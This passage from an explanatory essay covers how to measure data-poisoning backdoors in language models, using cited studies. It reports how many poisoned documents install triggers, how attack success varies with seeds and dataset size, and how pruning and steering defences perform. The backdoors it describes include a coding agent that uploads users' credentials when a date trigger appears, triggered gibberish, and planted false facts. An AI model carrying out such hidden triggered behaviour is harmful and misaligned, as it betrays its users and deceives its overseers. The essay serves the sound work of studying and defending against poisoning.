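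Other researchers, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), repeated the attack in *Train Once, Answer All*. They found that the trigger increased gibberish only in the poisoned model, which otherwise behaved like the clean one. To save money, they ran the poisoning and nine other experiments in a single training run, so their clean model lacks all ten changes to the training data. This hardly affects the gibberish result, since none of the other nine experiments involves the trigger, but it matters more for ordinary performance. One of those experiments put answers to benchmark questions into the training data, which raised scores on the most-repeated questions by 19 percentage points. That increase would have hidden any slight drop in the same scores caused by the poison.

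The cut-off of 100 is a convention. Souly and colleagues count an attack as successful if adding the trigger raises average perplexity by more than 50, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Any cut-off will also produce some errors. Some of the instructions ask for a one-word answer, and if the judging model gives a correct word a probability of 0.5%, that answer has a perplexity of 200. Such errors should be about equally common in the clean models, which is another reason to test them.

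The opposite error, overlooking damage because the attack seems to have failed, is harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues also poisoned models to comply with harmful requests. A safety classifier found no consistent increase in unsafe answers after the chatbot training, so the attack failed as measured by ASR. But when the trigger was present, these models often produced incoherent text, while an unpoisoned model given the same triggered prompt still wrote sentences. The poison had caused a loss that appeared only with the trigger, without producing the target behaviour. In one published example, the model keeps repeating a meaningless phrase. Repetition is easy to predict, so such text can have a low perplexity and might well have passed the gibberish test.

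Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gibberish attack does not affect general capabilities on untriggered inputs. The perplexity results support only the narrower claim that the poisoned models still write fluently. A model that had become worse at arithmetic or history could still give its wrong answers in fluent English.

They also ran eight standard multiple-choice tests and report no significant differences for poisoned models, although they publish scores only for unpoisoned ones. Several of these tests could hardly have revealed a loss. The unpoisoned models scored between 18% and 25% on two of them, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a poisoned model couldn't score much worse. Scores had far more room to fall on the science test SciQ, where the same unpoisoned models scored 75% to 82%.

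### A loss that no trigger reveals

Belief manipulation, the attack in the same study that uses no trigger, needs a different comparison. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs for factual comparison, such as the areas of Texas and California. The attack favoured one side of each pair, always the wrong one in the factual pairs. The researchers then tested the models on ten questions per pair that they had not trained on, comparing the probability of an answer favouring the attacker's side with that of an answer favouring the other.

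The poisoned models consistently preferred the attacker's side on both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues could measure this only by comparing them with unpoisoned models. Suppose a clean model prefers the attacker's side in 50% of pairs and a poisoned one in 75%, whatever else the prompt contains. Adding a suspected trigger changes neither rate, so the difference-in-differences is zero. Comparing the two models on untriggered inputs shows the full 25-point effect.

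For the factual pairs, this is a loss of accuracy on untriggered inputs, but a general test would almost certainly miss it. If one question in a 1,000-question exam concerned a manipulated fact, getting it wrong would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. To detect the loss, the tester has to know which subjects to ask about. It is debatable whether the product pairs involve a loss of performance, since neither brand of printer is the correct answer. They do show that a model can become less trustworthy without any change in what an accuracy test measures.

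### What an average can hide

ToxScreen's matched clean controls allow a much broader comparison of ordinary ability. Hughes and colleagues gave the models four multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun or blank refers to) and TruthfulQA (avoiding popular misconceptions). For every attack, the poisoned models' mean accuracy over the four tests was within roughly 2.5 points of the clean controls' mean.

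TruthfulQA scores changed much more, by up to 10 points. Accuracy on this test tended to fall in models poisoned to comply with harmful requests and to rise in models poisoned to be negative, either in general or about Elon Musk. The two findings are compatible because a change of 10 points on one test out of four moves the average by only 2.5 points. Averaging over attacks can shrink the change further because gains and losses offset each other. If one model loses 7.5 points on TruthfulQA, another gains 10 and nothing else changes, the average over both models and all four tests moves by about 0.3 points.

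A gain of 10 points means that the model behaves differently when no trigger is present, even though its performance hasn't degraded. This is possibly because the right answer to a TruthfulQA question often denies something many people believe. Training on very negative answers might make a model more likely to deny things, and training on compliance might make it more likely to agree. A tester could check this guess by looking at which answers changed.

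Chance could also explain a difference in scores. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so if two models each have a true accuracy of about 50%, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of nearly 5 points when treated as a difference between separate samples. A shift of 10 points is about four standard errors and would be very surprising in a single comparison. But six base models, three kinds of target behaviour and four tests make 72 comparisons, even before counting different triggers. If the poison had no effect and the comparisons were independent, about 3.6 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97.5%.

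The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 72 comparisons, a TruthfulQA shift has to exceed about 8.4 points to be statistically significant. The largest shift does, but one of 7.5 points does not. So the choice of questions probably can't explain the biggest changes, though it could explain many of the smaller ones.

This calculation leaves out randomness in training. Two clean models fine-tuned with different random seeds may differ by several points on TruthfulQA, and Hughes and colleagues attribute the small changes on the other tests to such noise. Training several clean controls for one configuration would show how large this noise is. The comparison is also limited because the controls train on slightly less data than the poisoned models.

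The pattern of falls and rises would be better evidence than any single shift, because chance is unlikely to move scores consistently one way under compliance attacks and the other way under negativity attacks. However, the pattern is less clear in a companion post to the paper, where Hughes, Xing and colleagues report swings from roughly −7.5 to +10 points in both compliance and sentiment attacks, without saying which direction goes with which attack. The poison probably did change some models' answers to TruthfulQA, but it is less certain that the direction of the change depends on the target behaviour.

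Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could treat an abnormal TruthfulQA score as a sign of tampering. But their measurement depends on a matched clean model, which the defender they describe does not have. Without one, it is hard to know what score would be normal.

The four tests also don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is an important part of a chatbot's ordinary performance. Hughes and colleagues report that their poisoned models were significantly more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks. Such a model is less safe even for users who never type the trigger, and accuracy scores don't measure that loss.

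### Showing that a loss is small

A finding of "no significant difference" between poisoned and clean models means only that the data don't rule out equal performance, but many studies report it as if it showed that the models perform equally well. Suppose a clean control model scores 60% on a test of 200 questions and a poisoned model scores 59%. The measured loss is 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.6 to 10.6 points. The difference isn't significant, but the poison may still have lowered the model's score by 10 points. Smaller tests are more likely to find no significant difference.

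To show that a loss is small, an experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a loss would be tolerable, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show, for instance, that a cheaper drug isn't meaningfully worse than an established one. With a tolerated loss of 2 points and accuracies near 60%, invented results could come out in any of these ways:

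| Questions per model | Measured loss | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Loss shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | −8.6 to 10.6 | No | No |
| 18,400 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 18,400 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 74,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the poison has measurably reduced performance, but the experimenter can be confident that the loss is smaller than the agreed limit. The limit has to be agreed before the results are known, because otherwise it is tempting to choose one that the interval already satisfies.

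The number of questions needed is large. If both models have an accuracy of about p and answer separate sets of questions, estimating the difference to within a margin m (as a fraction) at 95% confidence takes

**Questions per model = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ m)²**

For p = 0.6 and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 196² ≈ 18,400. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

Even 18,400 questions may be too few for a convincing test. If the poison did no harm, the measured loss would still be above zero about half the time, and the interval would then extend past 1 point, failing a test that tolerates a loss of 1 point. Giving a harmless poison an 80% chance of passing takes about 37,700 questions per model.

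Giving the poisoned and clean models the same questions means the test needs far fewer of them, just as pairing prompts does for success rates. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions, about 3,800 questions are enough for a margin of 1 point. TruthfulQA's 817 questions would give a margin of about 2.2 points. Poisoned and clean models fine-tuned from the same base often agree on most questions, so pairing should usually help.

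A limit on the average loss has the weakness seen in ToxScreen, where a 10-point loss on one test could appear as an average loss of only 2.5 points. It is safer to set a limit for each ability that matters and require the model to meet all of them. This requirement doesn't increase the risk of wrongly declaring a damaged model acceptable, so the experimenter needs no Bonferroni correction. However, an undamaged model becomes more likely to miss at least one limit by chance, so the tests have to be larger.

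Extra questions don't reduce the uncertainty from differences between training runs, which also affects the 0.2-point gap in Hu and colleagues' benchmark scores.

### Damage from removing a backdoor

A defence that removes a backdoor can harm the rest of the model. Experimenters can measure that harm by applying the defence to both the poisoned model and the clean control model, as Xu and colleagues did for fine-pruning. If both models' scores fall by 5 points, the method does damage whether or not a backdoor is present, whereas a larger fall in the poisoned model suggests that removing the backdoor also removed something else.

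Hughes and colleagues pruned their poisoned models, meaning they removed parts of them, to test whether a backdoor occupies a smaller part of the network than general ability does. If it does, pruning should destroy the backdoor first. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects with four options per question. Before pruning, the models scored about 58%. The table gives approximate results after removing half of the parts in question. Attention heads and MLP layers are two kinds of component in language models.

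| Target behaviour | Parts pruned | ASR, before and after | Share of ASR left | MMLU after | Share of MMLU score above guessing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Attention heads | 21%, 10% | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Complying with harmful requests | MLP layers | 21%, 7% | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Individual weights | 21%, 2% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
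| Negative tone | Attention heads or MLP layers | 46%, 26% | 57% | 44% | 58% |

Hughes and colleagues report that the compliance models keep about 75% of their MMLU score after heads or layers are pruned, and conclude that the backdoor degrades faster than general ability. But guessing would score 25%, so an MMLU score of 44% is 19 points above guessing, compared with 33 points before pruning, or 58% of the original advantage. On this measure, pruning MLP layers still harms the backdoor considerably more than it harms general ability, but the gap for attention heads is small. The ASR may also have a floor above zero, since a clean model complies with some harmful requests. Subtracting that rate would make the backdoor's decline look steeper, and testing pruned clean models would show by how much.

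For negative tone, Hughes and colleagues found that the backdoor and general ability declined together. When they pruned 90% instead of half, MMLU fell to 24%, the level of guessing, while the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%. Either the negative tone survived when the model lost almost everything else it had learned, or the judge misclassified broken text as hostile. Pruning a clean model by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations here too, because any "negative" answers from that model could not come from a backdoor.

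A falling ASR is just as ambiguous, because it falls both when a model returns to normal and when the model becomes too damaged to carry out the target behaviour. After individual weights were pruned, the compliance models had an ASR of only 2%, but they had also lost most of their exam performance. An experimenter can tell repair from damage by checking whether the model now answers triggered prompts well, not just whether the target behaviour is gone.

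The choice of test affects whether the damage is visible. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. A direction from a published method for recognising models with hidden behaviour worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but someone who had downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

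Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. This makes sense because a multiple-choice test usually only requires the model to give the right option a higher probability than three others. In a written answer, the model has to choose hundreds of tokens in a row, and each one becomes part of the text it continues from. If steering gave each token an independent 1% chance of making the answer go wrong, 87% of 200-token answers would go wrong, compared with 1% of one-token answers.

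The same gap could affect comparisons between a clean model and a poisoned one that nobody has tried to repair. ToxScreen's four tests are all multiple-choice, as are the eight that Zhang and colleagues used, so both sets of scores are weak evidence about longer answers. To test longer answers, an experimenter can have people or a language model compare answers from both models without knowing which model wrote which, or use tasks with checkable results, such as writing a working program.

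*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses steering to defend against a related problem, prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of an AI agent that reads it. Russinovich keeps a steering direction for a model only if it passes tests of effectiveness and capability that he specified in advance. Across five models, the defence kept 93% to 100% of performance on ordinary tasks, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. Among the other defences he measured on capable models, those that stopped more attacks either lost 22% to 89% of ordinary performance or required retraining the model.

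### How clean quality falls with the poisoning rate

A further question is how quickly the loss on untriggered text grows as the share of poison in the training data rises. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this without backdoors, by corrupting part of the pre-training data and measuring the overall damage. They trained poisoned and clean models with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule, then computed both models' perplexity on the same clean text. Their measure of degradation is

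**Δ = perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model − 1**

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned model 20.4, Δ is 2%. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that training minimises, so for small changes Δ nearly equals the difference between the two models' losses.

In these experiments, Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data. The exponent a determines how much the damage falls when an attacker uses less poison. Halving the poisoning rate halves the damage if a = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a = 2. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and both a and C changed with model size and training length.

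Halder and colleagues show why an exponent between whole numbers is surprising. The clean model can be pictured as resting at the bottom of a smooth bowl whose height is the loss on clean data. A small amount of poison shifts the resting point sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom, height increases with the square of the distance, so the extra loss should normally be proportional to ε². A non-integer exponent means that some part of this picture doesn't hold.

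They propose an explanation based on rare but informative examples, and work it out exactly for a simple regression problem in which extreme values are fairly common and a cut-off limits how much any single example can count. A high cut-off lets the model learn more from rare clean examples, but it also gives poisoned examples more influence. The cut-off that balances these effects depends on the amount of poison, and that dependence produces the unusual exponent. If q measures how quickly extreme values become rarer (a higher q means fewer of them), the exponent is q ÷ (q + 2) when clean data is scarce relative to the number of quantities the model has to learn, and 2 − 2 ÷ q when it is plentiful. When clean data is scarce, a single poisoned example can outweigh the few clean ones that bear on the same quantity, whereas plentiful clean data dilutes its influence.

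For q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, which their simulations confirm. The difference matters for extrapolation. If a poisoning rate of 1% raises perplexity by 4%, the predicted increase at a rate of 0.01% is 0.4% with an exponent of 0.5, 0.04% with an exponent of 1, and 0.0004% with the exponent of 2 that the bowl suggests.

It is less clear how far the theory applies to real language models. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time acts like the cut-off in their regression problem, but present this as a modelling hypothesis. They also use more poison in their experiments than backdoor studies typically do, and warn that the power law may not hold at very small poisoning rates. An experimenter who poisons 0.001% of the data therefore can't use the power law to predict the loss of performance, and still has to compare the poisoned model with a clean control.

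## How much poison, and how many training runs

Halder and colleagues measured poison as a share of the training data, as many poisoning studies do. If the dataset is always the same size, the results can't show whether this share matters or the number of poisoned examples does. Suppose the developer of the review classifier always trains on 10,000 reviews, and finds that 50 planted reviews don't install the backdoor but 500 do. The model may need somewhere between 50 and 500 planted reviews, or it may need between 0.5% and 5% of the data. In a dataset of 10 million reviews, 500 planted reviews would be enough if the number matters, but an attacker would need at least 50,000 if the share matters.

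To separate the explanations, the developer has to vary the size of the dataset as well. This table gives the poisoning rate for nine combinations:

| Planted reviews | 1,000 reviews in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

If only the count matters, the ASR will be the same along each row. If only the rate matters, the ASR will be the same in the three cells marked 0.5%, although they contain 5, 50 and 500 planted reviews. Only the number of clean reviews changes along a row, so testing whether the rate matters at a given count means testing whether extra clean data weakens the backdoor.

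### The same 1% at different sizes

Image researchers ran into this problem before language models became the main subject. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested four attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% while increasing the size of the training set. Two attacks use a small patch as a trigger, and the other two try to make the model misclassify one particular image without a trigger.

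| Attack | 5 poisoned of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 200 of 20,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (no trigger) | 46% | 63% | 76% | 78% |
| Convex polytope (no trigger) | 100% | 88% | 76% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 56% | 53% |

Convex polytope looks far stronger than the clean-label backdoor with 5,000 images, but weaker with 50,000. The standard errors, at about 7 points or less, are much too small to explain the reversal. Two papers could therefore both report results "at 1% poison" and rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage alone is not a usable measure of an attacker's budget.

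Their experiment doesn't show that the number of poisoned images is the right measure, because that number and the dataset grew together. The clean-label backdoor seems to need a few hundred poisoned images, regardless of what else is in the data. Convex polytope did worse with a hundred times as many poisoned images. The added clean images may have diluted their effect, or the method may work less well when it has to coordinate many images. Keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while the dataset grows would distinguish these explanations.

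### 250 documents among billions of tokens

In the largest experiment of this kind, Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the size of the model and the amount of training data. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, which makes 24 configurations. With three random seeds for each, they trained 72 models.

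The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The threshold for success was again a rise of more than 50 in average perplexity, which Souly and colleagues measured on the models' continuations of 300 test prompts. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The attack never succeeded with 100 documents.

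The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. If the attack required poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data, and 250 documents were barely enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400.

This rules out a fixed rate, but the number of poisoned documents needed could still vary somewhat and count as "near-constant". Models that trained on more text were mostly also bigger, and bigger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by clean data. Only the extra runs with half and double the text vary the clean data while keeping the model the same, and they cover a fourfold range. The tested counts are also so widely spaced that the final results would have looked the same if the number needed had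 risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. A rise that large is less likely because, in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes developed the backdoor at similar points in training, after similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with their English-to-German backdoor. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B from a version saved halfway through, with overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. All runs were the same length, so those with higher rates processed more poisoned examples in total. To separate the effects of rate and count, they compared the runs at the points where each had processed the same number of poisoned examples. Runs with lower rates had processed much more clean text by then, but their attack success rates were about the same.

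The result held in fine-tuning too. With the Llama chat model, they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with five runs per setting, and the ASR hardly changed. They summarised these results with a fitted formula, in which k is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

**ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)**

As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero and the size of the dataset stops mattering. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives an ASR of 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. With 50, it gives about 86% for both. Clean data therefore has some effect while the backdoor is only partly learned, but almost none afterwards. For any given ASR, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about three more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one describes their data but is not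 a general law.

### Dense batches and later clean training

Even within these experiments, the results depended somewhat on how the poisoned examples were grouped, as well as on their number. Training programs process examples in batches and update the model's weights after each batch. In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues varied how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of it was poison (10%, 25% or 50%). For a given number of poisoned examples, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but models needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them.

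They suggest this happens because a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so 512 poisoned ones go into one update at a density of 50% and about five updates at 10%. So the number of poisoned updates may be closer to the real cause than the number of poisoned examples. When a few hundred poisoned documents are scattered over an entire pre-training run, hardly any batch contains two of them, and the two numbers are almost equal.

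The timing of the clean data also matters. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, clean training before the poison gave no protection. They took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training batches and gave each the same poison at the same learning rate (the setting that determines how far each update moves the weights). All three reached a high ASR after four batches made up entirely of poison.

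Later clean training slowly lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the German backdoor over at least 1,700 batches, at different speeds in models that had all started near 100%. One model lost the behaviour faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 batches, so a single later measurement can't establish which backdoor lasts longer. In the Llama experiments, putting all the poison first and following it with 100,000 clean examples brought the ASR down to almost zero. The finding that clean data hardly matters applies to poison spread evenly through training, where some of it always comes near the end.

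### A sweep of 161 fine-tuning runs

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (September 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately for a more complicated behaviour. Their models are agents for software tasks. When the date in the agent's standing instructions falls in 2026, the poisoned agent adds a command that uploads the user's credentials. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%.

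No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and a model trained on 3,181 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6%. Similar proportions of poison therefore gave opposite results at different counts, as in the table of planted reviews.

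Every run went through its data twice, so runs with less data also had fewer weight updates. A run with 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples had about 97 updates, compared with 398 for the full dataset. Too few updates could explain some of the failures, but not all of them, because runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples also failed when they had 3,181 clean ones and at least 200 updates.

Pallakonda and colleagues' further argument against the rate is much weaker. When they grouped the runs by rate, installation was less common at 35–45% poison (6 of 17 runs) than at 25–35% (22 of 48), and they conclude that there is no steady trend. But a dip of that size could easily be chance, and the overall trend is steep, from none of 18 runs below 15% poison to all four runs above 65%. The steep trend is expected because the clean data varies only fourfold, so the runs with the highest rates also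 tend to have high counts.

Clean data made a large difference to something that their definition of installation leaves out. They also measured how often each installed model issued the attacker's command without the trigger:

| Clean examples | Installed models | Models with false activation of 2% or less | Median false activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
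| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With 795 clean examples, a typical "installed" model uploads credentials on 94% of requests without the trigger, so adding the trigger can raise that figure by at most 6 points. The model has learned to upload credentials but has barely learned to wait for the trigger date. Most of these attacks therefore failed when judged by the difference-in-differences. The claim that "the count matters, not the rate" holds here for learning the target behaviour, but not for tying it to the trigger.

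Pallakonda and colleagues attribute the false activations to the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Of the models with an installed backdoor, 31 of 36 had a false activation rate of 2% or less when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. But the number of clean examples fits the table at least as well. The rate was 2% or less in 34 of 35 models trained with at least 1,988 clean examples, and in 4 of 28 trained with fewer. That cut-off was chosen after looking at the results, which makes the fit look better, so the question is open. Testing larger datasets with the same ratios would settle it.

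### Two successes and two failures

Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their seeds:

| Run | ASR | At least 90%? | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | Yes | 0.2743 |
| B | 99.6% | Yes | 0.2767 |
| C | 88.6% | No | 0.2763 |
| D | 23.1% | No | 0.2809 |

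The average ASR is about 78%, but none of the four models obeys the trigger roughly three times out of four. Two practically always obey it, one usually does, and one mostly ignores it. Four models with an ASR of 78% each would have the same average, though none would reach the 90% bar for a successful installation. Counting successful installations can also mislead, because run C missed the bar by less than its margin of error on 1,000 prompts. It is safest to publish every run's ASR.

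These runs had 2,000 poisoned examples, more than twice the lowest number at which installation was possible, so installation is common from about 1,000 examples but far from reliable. The training loss was little help in identifying runs with a low ASR. Run C had a slightly lower loss than run B but a clearly lower ASR.

A researcher who had trained only run A might have tested it on thousands of prompts and reported an ASR of 99.7% with a tiny margin of error. That margin would be correct for run A. It would reveal nothing about run D, just as measuring one patient's blood pressure a thousand times doesn't show how a drug affects other patients. If an experimenter trains R models and tests each on n prompts, the uncertainty in the average ASR has two parts:

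**Variance of the average = (variance between runs ÷ R) + (variance between answers ÷ (R × n))**

More prompts shrink only the second part, so a claim about the effect of a given amount of poison needs repeated training runs. In this example, treating all 4,000 answers as independent would give a margin of about 1.3 points either way. But the four runs have a standard deviation of 37 points, so the standard error of their average is about 18 points, and testing a million prompts per model would hardly change it. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 55 runs.

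Few studies have the budget for 55 runs. If a backdoor is installed in two of four runs, the 95% interval for the chance of installation is about 7% to 93%, which is why Pallakonda and colleagues give no probabilities for individual combinations. A consistent result across many combinations is much stronger evidence. Souly and colleagues had three successes in three runs for one configuration with 250 documents, which on its own would still be compatible with a 37% chance of success. But they had eight such configurations. If the chance is the same in all of them, 24 successes in 24 runs put it above 88% with 95% confidence, and 24 failures with 100 documents put it below 12%.

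Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that image-poisoning studies have also relied on few trials. The papers introducing two of the attacks they tested used 30 and 50 trials, all on the same pre-trained models, and another paper showed only ten trials on CIFAR-10. With five successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 24% to 76%. For their own main results, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment, each time retraining a classifier with a new random choice of starting model, target and images to poison.

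That design also captures variation from the choice of examples, which changing the seed does not. In the agent experiments, every run drew its examples from the same two shuffled lists, so a larger run contains all the examples of a smaller one. This makes neighbouring runs easier to compare, but the 161 runs test only one collection of poisoned conversations, and another collection might have a different threshold.

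Hu and colleagues, whose poisoned agents were described earlier, did only one training run at each of their lower poisoning rates. With the rare-string trigger, they lowered the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% and then 0.0005%. The share of prompts that produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% to 0.8%, then rose to 1.4%. They attribute the rise to using a single seed. Chance variation among the prompts could also explain it, since the difference is between roughly 8 and 14 prompts out of about 1,000. The 20.0% starting point is a bigger problem because it comes from an unusually strong run. The three runs at 0.1% averaged 10.5%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. The backdoor certainly became much weaker at the lower rates, but the size of the drop depends on which 0.1% run is used for comparison.

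### Training the clean model once

Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one clean control for each of their two model sizes, much as Hu and colleagues compared three poisoned runs with a single clean one. Using one control saves money and does little to weaken the test of the attack itself, because the clean models never produced the attacker's command and there is no reason to expect that a clean model trained with another seed would.

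It is riskier when the question is whether poison has damaged ordinary performance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation s, and the experimenter has R_P poisoned runs and R_C clean ones, then

**Standard error of the difference = s × √(1/R_P + 1/R_C)**

Suppose scores vary between training runs with standard deviation s. With three poisoned runs and one clean run, the difference between the average poisoned and clean scores has a standard error of 1.15s. Two runs of each reduce it to s for the same amount of training. With only one clean run, the standard error stays above s, however many poisoned models the experimenter trains. One clean run also gives no estimate of how much clean scores vary, so the experimenter has to assume that they vary as much as the poisoned ones.

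The 4-billion-parameter models in the *SilentCall* study show how misleading a single clean run could be. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 175 programming problems, the base model scored 34.3%, the poisoned model 30.0% and the clean control 11.1%. The clean score is the odd one, and at 8 billion parameters the clean and poisoned models scored almost the same (36.0% and 36.9%). Yet comparing only the two smaller trained models would suggest that the poison improved programming by 19 points, a gap of more than four standard errors if the choice of problems is the only source of chance. The smaller clean model may have had an unlucky seed, or it may have done worse because it trained on half as many examples as the poisoned one. A few more clean runs, some with extra harmless examples, could show which explanation is right.

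Two other poisoned versions of the smaller model scored 29.4% and 34.0%, but these scores don't independently confirm the first result. Both versions continued training from the first poisoned model, so any effects of its random seed carried over. Pallakonda and colleagues faced a similar problem when their poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points below the clean one on BBQ, a test of social bias. Because they have only one clean run, they don't attribute the difference to the poison.

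### Constant within one setup

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. Pallakonda and colleagues agree that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, yet none of their backdoors installed with fewer than 750 examples. These findings are compatible because the number needed may barely change as clean data is added within one setup, but be quite different in another setup.

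Other studies widen the range. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), in which the target behaviour was to begin an answer with "Sure", reports a threshold of about 50 examples for fine-tuning datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. These are the thresholds side by side:

| Target behaviour | Training stage | What counted as success | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
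| Gibberish | Pre-training | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | More than 100 documents, at most 250 |
| Switching to German (GPT-3.5) | Fine-tuning | ASR above 80% | 50 to 90 examples |
| Beginning with "Sure" | Fine-tuning | "Sure" in nearly all triggered answers | About 50 examples |
| Uploading credentials | Fine-tuning | ASR of at least 90% | At least 750 examples, commonly 1,000 or more |

We can't tell from the table why one number is higher than another, because the setups differ in so many ways. Producing an exact command alongside a correct one may be harder to learn than producing gibberish, but the studies also used different models, training methods and definitions of success. The definition alone can determine whether an attack counts as successful. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, about 50 examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 answer "Sure" almost every time, but it then stopped without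 giving any harmful content, so the ASR was about zero when success required harmful content.

Even with the same model, the same number of poisoned examples can give very different results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned a 3-billion-parameter model in several attack scenarios. On one task, 100 poisoned examples (1% of the data) produced an attack success rate of at least 99% in some scenarios, while in others the rate stayed below 8% even with 2% of the data poisoned.

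The comparison also depends on whether poison is counted in documents or tokens. Hu and colleagues' lowest poisoning rate was equivalent to 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 in the gibberish experiment. But their documents were much shorter and totaled about 500,000 tokens, close to the gibberish experiment's 420,000. With a similar amount of poisoned text, the gibberish attack succeeded at every model size, while Hu and colleagues' attack produced its command for 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts.

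Sometimes a single training setting affects the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data does. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch to German, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for an attack success rate above 80%, even as the dataset grew a hundredfold. With the dataset fixed at 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

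## Whether results carry over to other attacks and models

If the learning rate alone can change a result that much, a finding from one experiment may not hold for another attack or model. Yet researchers usually run these experiments to learn about models they haven't tested.

Suppose the developer of the review classifier measures an ASR of 94% with "isinglass" and concludes that language models are vulnerable to poisoning. That conclusion needs several premises:

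1. The planted reviews caused the result, and another training run would repeat it.
2. Other triggers would work about as well as "isinglass".
3. Other target behaviours would be about as easy to plant as the label "positive".
4. Models of other families and sizes would learn the backdoor too.
5. The backdoor would survive any training that comes after the poison.
6. The attacks that researchers test resemble the ones that models in use will face.

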